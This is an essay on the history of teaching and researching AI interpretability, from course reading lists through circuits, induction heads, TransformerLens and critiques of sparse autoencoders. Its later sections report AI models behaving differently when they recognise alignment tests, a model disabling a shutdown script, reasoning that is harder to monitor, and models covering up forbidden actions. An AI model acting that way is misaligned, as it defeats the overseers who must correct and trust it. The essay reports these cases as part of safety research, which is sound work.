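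Chen assigned 44 papers, not counting textbook chapters and notes on general algorithms. Fourteen of them were also main readings in the Harvard course two years later. The list did not include the SHAP paper, and Chen's course had no lecture on counterfactuals. Rudin was an author of at least six of the papers. Chen had written papers with Rudin, so the instructor's own research shaped what students read, as it did at Harvard.

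### Teaching practitioners in Washington and Edinburgh

Covert and Lee's *Lecture I* (2022) introduced an evening-style course at the University of Washington. Of about 50 students, 22 worked for Microsoft, six for Amazon and four for Boeing, and the median student had four and a half years of full-time work experience. Before each class, students had to write about a research paper and say whether they could use its method in their jobs.

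The course began with Leo Breiman's 2001 essay "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". Breiman contrasted statisticians who assume a simple model of how the data arose with those who let an algorithm find whatever predicts best, and defended the second group. Lee and Ian Covert likewise concluded that simple models often perform worse. They devoted three of ten lectures to feature importance and one to interpretable models. Students at Maine in 2021 and at Washington in 2022 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether an important decision ever requires a black box.

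Covert and Lee called the field "young and rapidly changing" and said that no single textbook covered it, though they thought Molnar's was "pretty good". They used recent papers instead, partly to give students practice in reading them. The University of Washington (2023) announced another version of the course for spring 2023, and the university's *CSE599F* (2024) was still a "special topics" course. The subject now has its own catalogue number, and the description in the University of Washington's *CSE574* still lists nearly all the topics in the 2022 plan.

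These syllabuses don't show whether students learned to use explanations well, but *Explainability in machine learning* provides some evidence from a course in Edinburgh. The course's nine lectures and four tutorials concentrated on SHAP, counterfactuals and a method for extracting rules from groups of decision trees. For the final project, students trained a model on data of their choice and used at least two explanation methods to persuade an imaginary stakeholder, such as a bank, to accept or reject the model.

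All the students passed, and about 89% used three or more methods. Most of those compared SHAP with LIME, although LIME had no lecture of its own. The instructors took this as a sign that students were checking whether feature importance was robust. This check is limited because LIME and SHAP share some weaknesses. However, 15% barely passed. Their code worked, but they used the explanations too little when arguing for or against the model.

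Of the 16 students who completed a questionnaire, 14 had not known the subject beforehand. The study reports a total score of 12,050 for course quality, which is an average of about 4.3 out of 5 if all 16 answered all twelve items. The students were rating their own learning, and there was no test before the course or comparison group. The more useful finding is that students had most difficulty interpreting the output of the methods. The professionals interviewed by Krishna and colleagues also struggled with this.

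The Edinburgh instructors taught Lipton's three levels of transparency but credited them to the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues instead of Lipton's original paper. Fleck described specialist claims passing into general teaching in much the same way.

### How durable the readings are

Semenova's *Interpretable and Explainable AI* (2026), a graduate course at Rutgers University, makes it possible to see which readings lasted. It still opened with Doshi-Velez and Kim, nine years after their paper appeared. Across the lists from Heidelberg, MIT, Maine, Harvard and Rutgers, nine papers occur at least three times:

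| Paper | Heidelberg 2018 | MIT 2020 | Maine 2021 | Harvard 2023 | Rutgers 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| LIME | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| SmoothGrad | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Network dissection | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Lipton | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| SHAP | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Integrated Gradients | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Caruana's pneumonia model | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
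| Experiment on whether people can follow a model | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |

No paper is on all five lists, and all nine date from 2015 to 2018. They include a definition, a critique, an experiment, an interpretable model and several competing methods. Teachers agreed more on which papers were worth discussing than on which methods were worth using. LIME stayed on reading lists even though students at Harvard and Rutgers went on to read about ways to fool it.

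The five reading lists are also not fully independent. Of the 19 readings Semenova named, 12 had been main readings at Harvard in 2023. The four papers on feature attribution are the same as Harvard's, in the same order. Suraj Srinivas, the guest lecturer on the failures of these methods, had helped teach the Harvard course. With Chen's borrowings, three of the five lists are related. Heidelberg's list is the best independent check, because Köthe and Rother compiled it before Lakkaraju's course existed. Five of their 55 papers were main readings at Harvard five years later, including LIME, SHAP and network dissection.

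Semenova revised the Harvard reading list substantially but kept most of its choices on feature attribution. Semenova dropped Lipton and added a 2020 paper on concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict concepts people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those concepts to choose a label. Semenova also spent a week on the many different models that can fit the same data equally well, a subject on Rudin's list of challenges.

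The ages of the readings suggest that courses were settling on a core set. The median reading was one year old at Heidelberg in 2018, four at Maine, three at Harvard and six at Rutgers. Part of the increase was unavoidable, since the Heidelberg seminar took place only two years after the LIME paper. Semenova also named no papers for the four weeks on language models, multiple models and deployment, where recent work would be most likely. A fairer comparison is between the 19 Rutgers readings and those from Harvard's first seven weeks, whose median age was five. By that measure the core grew only about a year older in three years, so teachers were still replacing some of it.

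Other teachers' descriptions also varied in how established they made the subject sound. UT Austin's *Topics in Human-Centered Data Science* (2025) introduced undergraduates to the "emerging field" of explainable AI, while the University of Mannheim's *Seminar CS 717* (2026) offered "classical attribution methods". Both descriptions are defensible, because by 2026 students could learn LIME, SHAP and saliency maps as established techniques but had no agreed way to tell which explanation was right.

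Semenova presented mechanistic interpretability as a third approach, separate from interpretable models and post hoc explanation, and spent two weeks on it. The assigned papers were Olah and colleagues' 2020 introduction to circuits and a 2023 paper that used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable units in a small language model. Both had appeared as long, illustrated web articles.

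## Web articles and exercises that first taught mechanistic interpretability

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the introduction to circuits that Semenova assigned at Rutgers, first appeared in March 2020 in Distill, an online journal of illustrated machine learning articles. Its six authors, who all worked at OpenAI, observed that most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network. They asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours studying single neurons and the connections between them. The article introduced a series of invited articles and comments, and readers could join the project through Distill's chat channel.

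### Three claims about neural networks

Olah and colleagues based their approach on three claims, which they called speculative:

- **Features** are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and often to a single neuron.
- **Circuits** consist of features and the weights that connect them. Like features, they are open to rigorous study.
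- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" compares its three claims about neural networks with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

Many researchers doubted even the first claim and thought that image classifiers responded mainly to texture. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the series, explains that the dispute mattered because researchers might be able to reverse engineer an entire network if every neuron and connection had a meaning.

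Curve detectors were also the main example in *Zoom In*. These are neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and they respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four concern what activates them:

- Images that a computer optimises to activate a neuron show curves.
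- The photographs that activate it most contain curves at the expected angle.
- It responds to artificial drawings of curves but not strongly to straight lines or corners.
- If someone gradually rotates one of the photographs, the neuron's response fades and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.

The remaining arguments concern the circuit. Strong positive weights connect each curve detector to simpler detectors of the same orientation in the layer before, and these weights are arranged in a curve. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to find circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set the weights of an artificial detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test, because a copy based on a misreading of the weights would probably not work. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes the reconstruction in detail. Olah and colleagues conceded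 that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else and that they didn't know what many of the smaller weights did.

Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships. The researchers also found a neuron that detected only cars, but the next layer spread this feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this **superposition** and suspected that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders to separate such features.

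The researchers themselves described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in several image classifiers, which is little evidence that universality holds for complex features or in language models.

Olah and colleagues also cited Kuhn, whose description of fields without a paradigm they found "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability. Researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to evaluate the results. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted the kind of user studies Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed. Olah and colleagues suggested borrowing the standards of natural science instead. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The article's own form also fits Kuhn's description, since it builds a subject up from first principles and ends with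 its own glossary.

### The residual stream and the induction head

Olah had moved to Anthropic by December 2021, when *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to transformers, the design behind most large language models. The work began with toy models with at most two layers and only attention heads. GPT-3, by comparison, had 96 layers and alternated attention with blocks of neurons.

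A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Elhage and colleagues called the running total the **residual stream** and thought of it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Attention heads move information from one token's residual stream to another's. If *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the residual stream at token *j*, two formulas describe what a head does:

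*A*<sub>*ij*</sub> = softmax<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup> *W*<sub>*Q*</sub><sup>T</sup> *W*<sub>*K*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

output<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> *W*<sub>*O*</sub> *W*<sub>*V*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub>

The first gives the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to token *j*, which must be *i* itself or an earlier token. Softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The second gives what the head adds to the residual stream at *i*. Elhage and colleagues paired the weight matrices. The **QK circuit**, built around *W*<sub>*Q*</sub> and *W*<sub>*K*</sub>, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the **OV circuit**, built around *W*<sub>*O*</sub> and *W*<sub>*V*</sub>, determines what it copies from them.

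This separation explains an error in one-layer models. A head may learn to make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The words "in" and "at" affect only how much the head attends to "keep", and the words the head promotes depend only on "keep". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

Models with two layers can combine heads, and Elhage and colleagues found that small ones did so mainly to continue repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. Since B followed A the first time, B is a good guess for the next token. The model can reach it in two steps:

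1. In the first layer, a **previous-token head** copies information from each token to the one after it. The residual stream at B now also records that the token before it was A.
2. In the second layer, an **induction head** at the final A looks for a token that followed an earlier A. It finds B and copies it, which makes B a more likely prediction.

In the table, the induction head gives a score of 5 to a match and 0 to everything else. These scores are invented, but the shares of attention follow from them.

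| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Previous token, recorded by the first layer | none | A | B | C |
| Induction head's score, from position 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.7% | 98% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A one-layer model can't use this method, because the residual stream at B doesn't yet contain anything about the A before it.

To test their explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. The heads' weights also had the mathematical properties that matching and copying require.

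The example is also relevant to the dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The induction head's attention correctly shows that the prediction came from B, but not that the head attended to B because of the A before it, since that A receives almost no attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradient-based feature attribution methods might miss the same A.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls the lack of neurons in the models it studies a major weakness. Blocks of neurons hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the researchers had made little progress in understanding them. The paper reports similar induction heads in large models, but a student who starts with induction heads sees a much tidier mechanism than most of those in a real model.

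### A shared vocabulary

Elhage and colleagues published a problem set and videos with their article, and credited Neel Nanda, a co-author, with major improvements to how it taught the material. They admitted that other researchers already knew much of the mathematics. The article's new terms helped teachers by naming parts of a calculation that students would meet again in other papers. The Bau Lab, a university research group, assigned the article in a class meant to give students a common notation, and credited it with introducing the residual stream and the QK and OV circuits.

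At the end of 2022, Nanda published *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a long online glossary that collected this vocabulary and much more. He said he wanted to provide "a canonical source" for the field's concepts. Readers could look up terms they came across in papers, and newcomers could read from the top as an introduction. For the meaning of "interpretability" itself, he referred readers to Lipton and to Doshi-Velez and Kim.

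The definitions had changed since 2020. *Zoom In* defined a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input, and in practice as a direction in the network. Nanda's glossary defined it as a property of the input, such as being written in Python. Nanda defined a circuit as the part of a model that performs some understandable computation, and called both terms fuzzy. He also thought universality was probably false in its strongest version, which holds that a limited family of circuits reflects deep principles of how networks learn.

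The term "feature" remained ambiguous. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers used it sometimes for a component inside the model and sometimes for what that component represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The two senses lead to different research questions, one about what a model represents and the other about how it does so. A newcomer who learned the word from the glossary could misread a paper that used it in the other sense.

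### TransformerLens and the getting-started guides

After leaving Anthropic, Nanda tried to do independent research and was frustrated by the lack of public tools for looking inside models. In 2022, he wrote TransformerLens, a free software library inspired by Garcon, a tool that Anthropic's researchers used. In February 2023, the podcast AXRP introduced him as an independent researcher who was producing resources to help build the field.

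With a few lines of code, a TransformerLens user can load a language model, record its activations and change them while the model runs. To find induction heads, for example, a student could use a free online notebook to feed a small model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. Position 60 repeats the token from position 10, so an induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11, the one after that token's first appearance.

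Nanda also wrote guides for people with different amounts of time. He and Jess Smith wrote one on the basic skills, which they wanted to be "unintimidating". It now recommends a later guide as a better starting point. In the later guide, also from the end of 2022, learners write their own version of GPT-2, an early language model, in a notebook with automatic tests, then do a tutorial on TransformerLens and read the glossary. After that, they can replicate a paper or choose a problem from Nanda's list of 200. He advised them to spend at least a third of their time writing code. When a reader asked how long the first steps would take, his rough guesses added up to between 35 and 100 hours. *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* condensed Nanda's advice for participants in a weekend hackathon.

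By September 2025, Nanda had replaced the main guide with a new one. It allows at most a month for the basics, followed by research projects of one to five days, and recommends AI models as tutors. He also warned that several popular lines of research had become fads, including some of his own earlier work on toy models. He no longer expected anyone to reverse engineer a model completely, which had been the original goal of the research he was teaching.

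The TransformerLens library, first called EasyTransformer, has also changed. Its *Getting Started* warns that some older code no longer works. Version 2 moved the tools for sparse autoencoders to a separate library. Version 3, which supports more than 9,000 models, replaced the main interface. The old interface rearranged a model's weights to make analysis easier, but the new one leaves them unchanged by default. Someone who follows an old tutorial may therefore see different activations unless they turn on a compatibility setting. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain the library.

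### The ARENA exercises and the BlueDot unit

Callum McDougall wrote the best-known exercises for TransformerLens as part of ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for AI safety research. The exercises come with solutions, so people can work through them alone. Learners first build GPT-2 from scratch, then study induction heads, and later replicate a published analysis of how GPT-2 predicts the final name in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shops, then John gave a bottle of milk to Mary".

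Learners use activation patching to find the parts of the model responsible for this answer. They could change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and then replace one attention head's output at a time with its output from the original sentence. If this pushes the prediction back towards "Mary", the head carries information about who received the milk. By September 2025, the exercises also covered sparse autoencoders.

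BlueDot, a non-profit organisation, teaches the subject to people who may never write such code. *Unit 6* of its AI alignment course requires about two hours of reading. The five main readings include *Zoom In* and an informal explanation of research on sparse autoencoders. Two others address whether the research is worthwhile, which a coding exercise can easily leave out. One lists ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, and the other, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", disputes those benefits. The 21 optional resources include the ARENA exercises and Nanda's 2022 guide. One is an Anthropic paper from May 2024, so someone must have updated the list since then.

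### Speed, peer review and a narrow canon

People could learn mechanistic interpretability from web articles and exercises well before there was a general survey of it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* was about a year old when Nanda's glossary came out. In April 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* still described the most accessible introductions as "scattered in a blog or list format". That July, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* reported that there was still no comprehensive review of the field's findings to guide newcomers. By then, learners had been able to run the central experiments for more than a year.

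Much of this material had not gone through ordinary peer review. The Distill series consisted of invited articles. Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* online, and all 25 authors worked there. After publication, they found a programming error that had made the two-layer model look simpler than it was in one diagram. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that looked back over several tokens.

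The authors explained the mistake next to the original article, and Olah later reported that several researchers had reproduced the general results on induction heads. Conventional reviewers might well have missed the error, since it was in a supporting library's code. Still, replication is only a partial substitute for review. A student who completes an exercise with a known answer learns that the experiment works, but not whether the researchers chose a representative example or overlooked another explanation.

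A few people also strongly influenced what newcomers learned. Olah led both founding projects, and Nanda helped write the second before producing the glossary, the guides and the library. Nanda is also an author of five of the eight research projects that the TransformerLens page lists as examples. In his 2022 guide, he apologised for linking mostly to his own resources and explained that few other people were making them. That was a fair defence in such a small field, but learners who followed his links still got one researcher's view of what mattered.

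This view left out much of the older research on language and vision models. Williams and colleagues include that research in their own definition, but note that some people reserve the name "mechanistic interpretability" for the community around Distill and Anthropic, a usage Saphra and Wiegreffe had examined. In the founding articles, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that others had already suggested versions of their claims about features and universality. Elhage and colleagues discussed earlier studies of attention and of BERT, a language model from 2018, and referred readers to a review for the rest. They explained that the earlier studies had mostly described patterns, while they wanted a complete account of a mechanism.

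Readers of the articles would therefore have learned that the older research existed, but people who went straight to the exercises might not have. Only one of BlueDot's 26 resources has BERT in its title. This omission may have had a practical downside. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", the simple classifiers that language researchers had used widely before 2020. His 2025 guide lists probes among four essential techniques, along with activation patching and sparse autoencoders.

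Evidence about what learners did afterwards is mostly anecdotal. Joseph Bloom used TransformerLens to study models that choose actions in games and similar tasks. The library's page includes this project among its examples from users, and Bloom is now listed as a co-author in its recommended citation. Nanda joined Anthropic after a series of internships and now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that this was mostly luck, because people who enter a tiny, fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced members. Neither case shows how many people gave up on the exercises, or whether those who became researchers would have done so without them.

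## Two lists of open problems in mechanistic interpretability

In December 2022, Nanda began posting *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of research questions for people who had finished the exercises in his guides. In January 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), a group of about 30 that included Nanda, published a second list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most of the problems in the first list involve applying the field's methods to a new case, while many of those in the second concern whether the methods are sound.

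| | Nanda | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | One independent researcher | About 30 researchers from 18 organisations |
| Intended readers | Newcomers who want a project | Researchers and funders deciding what the field needs |
| Structure | Nine areas, with problems graded by difficulty | Methods and foundations, applications, social and political questions |
| Typical problem | Find out how a small model does one task | Find out which parts a network should be divided into |

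### Nanda's research projects

Nanda described his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* as partly "an ad" for the list. When he polled the audience at the start, many had some idea of what mechanistic interpretability was but weren't comfortable with it, and they knew enough about transformers for him to skip the slide explaining them. The list was for people like these, who could program but had not yet done research in the field.

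Nanda's list covers nine areas: toy language models, circuits in real language models, algorithmic tasks, superposition, training dynamics, tools, image models, reinforcement learning and the features that language models learn. He graded the problems from A, for beginners, to D, for the most ambitious.

One beginner's problem is to find out how a small transformer sorts a list of fixed length. The student trains it on sequences such as 4 6 2 9 | 2 4 6 9, where the numbers after the bar are the original four in ascending order. A single attention head could do this by attending, at each step, to the smallest number in the original list that is larger than the last one written, and copying it. After writing 4, for example, it would attend to 6.

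The student can check this in the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The score from 4 should be highest for 5 and fall steadily for larger numbers. If the student changes the 6 in the input to a 7, the attention should move to the 7. A list with two 4s is a harder test. A head that followed this rule would skip the second 4, so the explanation is incomplete if the model still sorts such lists correctly.

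A harder problem is to explain how GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of an early language model, completes three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should predict "O". The student could replace "Officer" with "Adviser", then restore the original output of one attention head at a time to see which heads bring back the "O". In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo traced the behaviour to eight of the model's 144 attention heads, which rely partly on the position of each word.

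Both problems suit a beginner. The student can immediately see whether the model's answer is right, the experiments need little compute, and earlier papers show what a finished explanation looks like. The problems resemble the puzzles of Kuhn's normal science, although one of the main examples to imitate, the induction head, had been known for only about a year when Nanda wrote the list.

### The foundations in question

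Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, led the writing of the 2025 list, *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*. Their co-authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. According to the announcement, Apollo combined the contributors' views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and the result doesn't necessarily reflect any one author's opinion. The paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September.

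"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The first and last steps raise problems that hardly occur in the sorting exercise, where the numbers are ready-made concepts and everyone knows what sorting is.

The first step is difficult because researchers have to choose the parts. Suppose the bank's letter-sorting network recognises threats of legal action. A researcher could look for a neuron that does this, but single neurons often respond to several different things, and the computation may be spread across several attention heads. The parts engineers built into the network may not be the ones that matter for understanding its computation.

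To find better parts, researchers need to know what counts as a feature. One researcher might describe the network's activations with separate features for legal threats and deadlines, while another might use a single feature for legal threats that set a deadline. If both descriptions reproduce the activations equally well, researchers need another reason to choose between them. Sharkey and colleagues thought the field lacked a theory that could provide that reason.

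The last step, validation, is difficult because a description can fit the cases that suggested it and fail elsewhere. Suppose a researcher reads the 20 letters that most strongly activate a unit, finds that all of them threaten legal action, and calls it a legal-threat unit. The unit may not respond to threats that don't mention a solicitor, or may respond weakly to thousands of letters about something else. The researcher should therefore test the unit on new letters and check whether switching it off changes the label the network gives a letter.

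A part of a network may matter even if nothing changes when a researcher removes it, because other parts sometimes compensate. Sharkey and colleagues complained that researchers had often treated hypotheses about components as conclusions. They recommended testing methods on networks whose workings people already know, and checking whether explanations help with practical tasks.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

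Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the most popular answer to the question of how to divide up a network. An SAE takes an activation vector *x* and calculates a strength *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, zero or positive, for each of its units. Each unit has a direction, and the SAE adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths to get a reconstruction *x̂*. In the basic version, training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

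The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many units, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Take a network with only two neurons, whose activations for one letter are (3, 4). The SAE has three units. Unit A has the direction (1, 0) and stands for legal threats, unit B has the direction (0, 1) and stands for deadlines, and unit C has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and stands for legal threats with a deadline. With λ = 0.1, three possible reconstructions cost:

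| Units used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3, B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Using unit C gives a lower training loss than using the other two, even if the next layer of the network uses legal threats and deadlines separately. An SAE has too few units to represent every combination, but it may well learn one for a combination that occurs often. The loss in the last row is slightly lower still, because the small error adds less to the loss than the reduced penalty removes. Later versions penalise the number of active units instead of their total strength. Weakening the units then no longer reduces the penalty, but using one unit instead of two still does.

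Sharkey and colleagues listed several limits of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Sparsity may be a poor guide to the concepts a network uses, and SAEs assume that concepts combine by simple addition. They also break down a network's activations without explaining the computation that produced them, and training them for large models takes a lot of compute.

Another limit is reconstruction error. In July 2024, Lucius Bushnaq, who later signed the list, started a series of notes, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that included an estimate of how much this error harms a model's performance. If researchers replace the activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction, Bushnaq (2024) wrote, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Studying a circuit would require SAEs at several layers, which might do more damage.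 Nanda agreed on the whole but replied that this conversion into computing power was hard to do accurately, and that nobody really knew how to judge an SAE's quality.

### The negative results of 2025

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind judged SAEs by whether they helped with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests sent to Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters. The requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

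The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which takes a learned weighted sum of all the activations at one layer. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few SAE units to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

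They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The lower rows give the drop in score when the linear probe was run on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
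| Drop with the original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop with an SAE further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A probe that used a single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 units did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

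SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the units that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws with simpler methods. They compared SAE probes with other probes on scarce, unbalanced, wrongly labelled or unfamiliar data, and found no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recalled that results often looked promising until they tried a stronger alternative. Nanda and Max Tegmark, who both signed the 2025 list, co-authored the study.

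Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted that the DeepMind experiment tested what people had hoped SAEs would do. Even an SAE that found every concept in the model might not make a better probe, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of those concepts. Another participant suggested using SAEs to predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request. The DeepMind team answered that the probes were only one reason for its pessimism. Other applications had failed too, and the team thought it would have been easier to find uses for SAEs if they were a major advance.

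Marks's objection is strong against the probes that used only a few units, but weaker against the drops in the table. The probes behind those drops could use the whole reconstruction, and they did worse because the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), tested the central claim more directly, using artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the result shows that a good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE has found the right features.

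Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring models and thought further work on them was worthwhile, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change priorities

In December 2025, eight members of the DeepMind team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and dropped the goal of reverse engineering networks completely. Three of them, Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Chughtai, had co-authored the January list, when Chughtai was still at Apollo.

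They were disappointed by the results of the ambitious approach, including their own work on SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. Newer models also did things that existing methods handled badly, such as using tools and writing out long chains of reasoning. The same models deceived people or behaved differently during tests, so researchers no longer had to invent examples of such behaviour.

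The team proposed starting each project from a safety goal, choosing a "proxy task" (a measurable task on current models that would show progress towards that goal), and trying the simplest methods first. Barez and colleagues class this approach as pragmatic, one of their six research orientations.

The main example was Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's alignment tests but had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The team had calculated the direction from just one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions another possible explanation, that the direction also contained concepts that caused misbehaviour, but describes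 it as unlikely.

In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

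On 3 December, Lindsey (2026), another signer of the 2025 list, described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. For years, the company's interpretability team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team had since moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrated on detecting misbehaviour that models don't mention in their written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

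The two teams gave partly opposite reasons. DeepMind's researchers had found that they could learn an impressive amount from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey worried that written reasoning was becoming less reliable as a source. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a future Gemini model disabled a shutdown script, researchers might not be able to learn why from its written reasoning.

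Anthropic was also investigating incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking", so Lindsey saw a growing need to look inside them, though a complete account of the network was no longer the main aim.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Some critics thought DeepMind's approach would discourage important discoveries. In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics and evolution, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs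 and wanted part of the field to continue it, but they thought too many researchers already preferred it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that researchers who look inside a model must do extra work and then compete on the same task with methods that don't require it. The projects that survive may be those with the best scores, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The DeepMind team had already tried to answer this concern by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others had to discover it. This tests whether researchers can find a single goal, but it doesn't measure progress towards understanding a whole network.

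Other defenders pointed to new results. Four days after the DeepMind essay, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which described progress in finding circuits that were simpler and more faithful to the model. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition.

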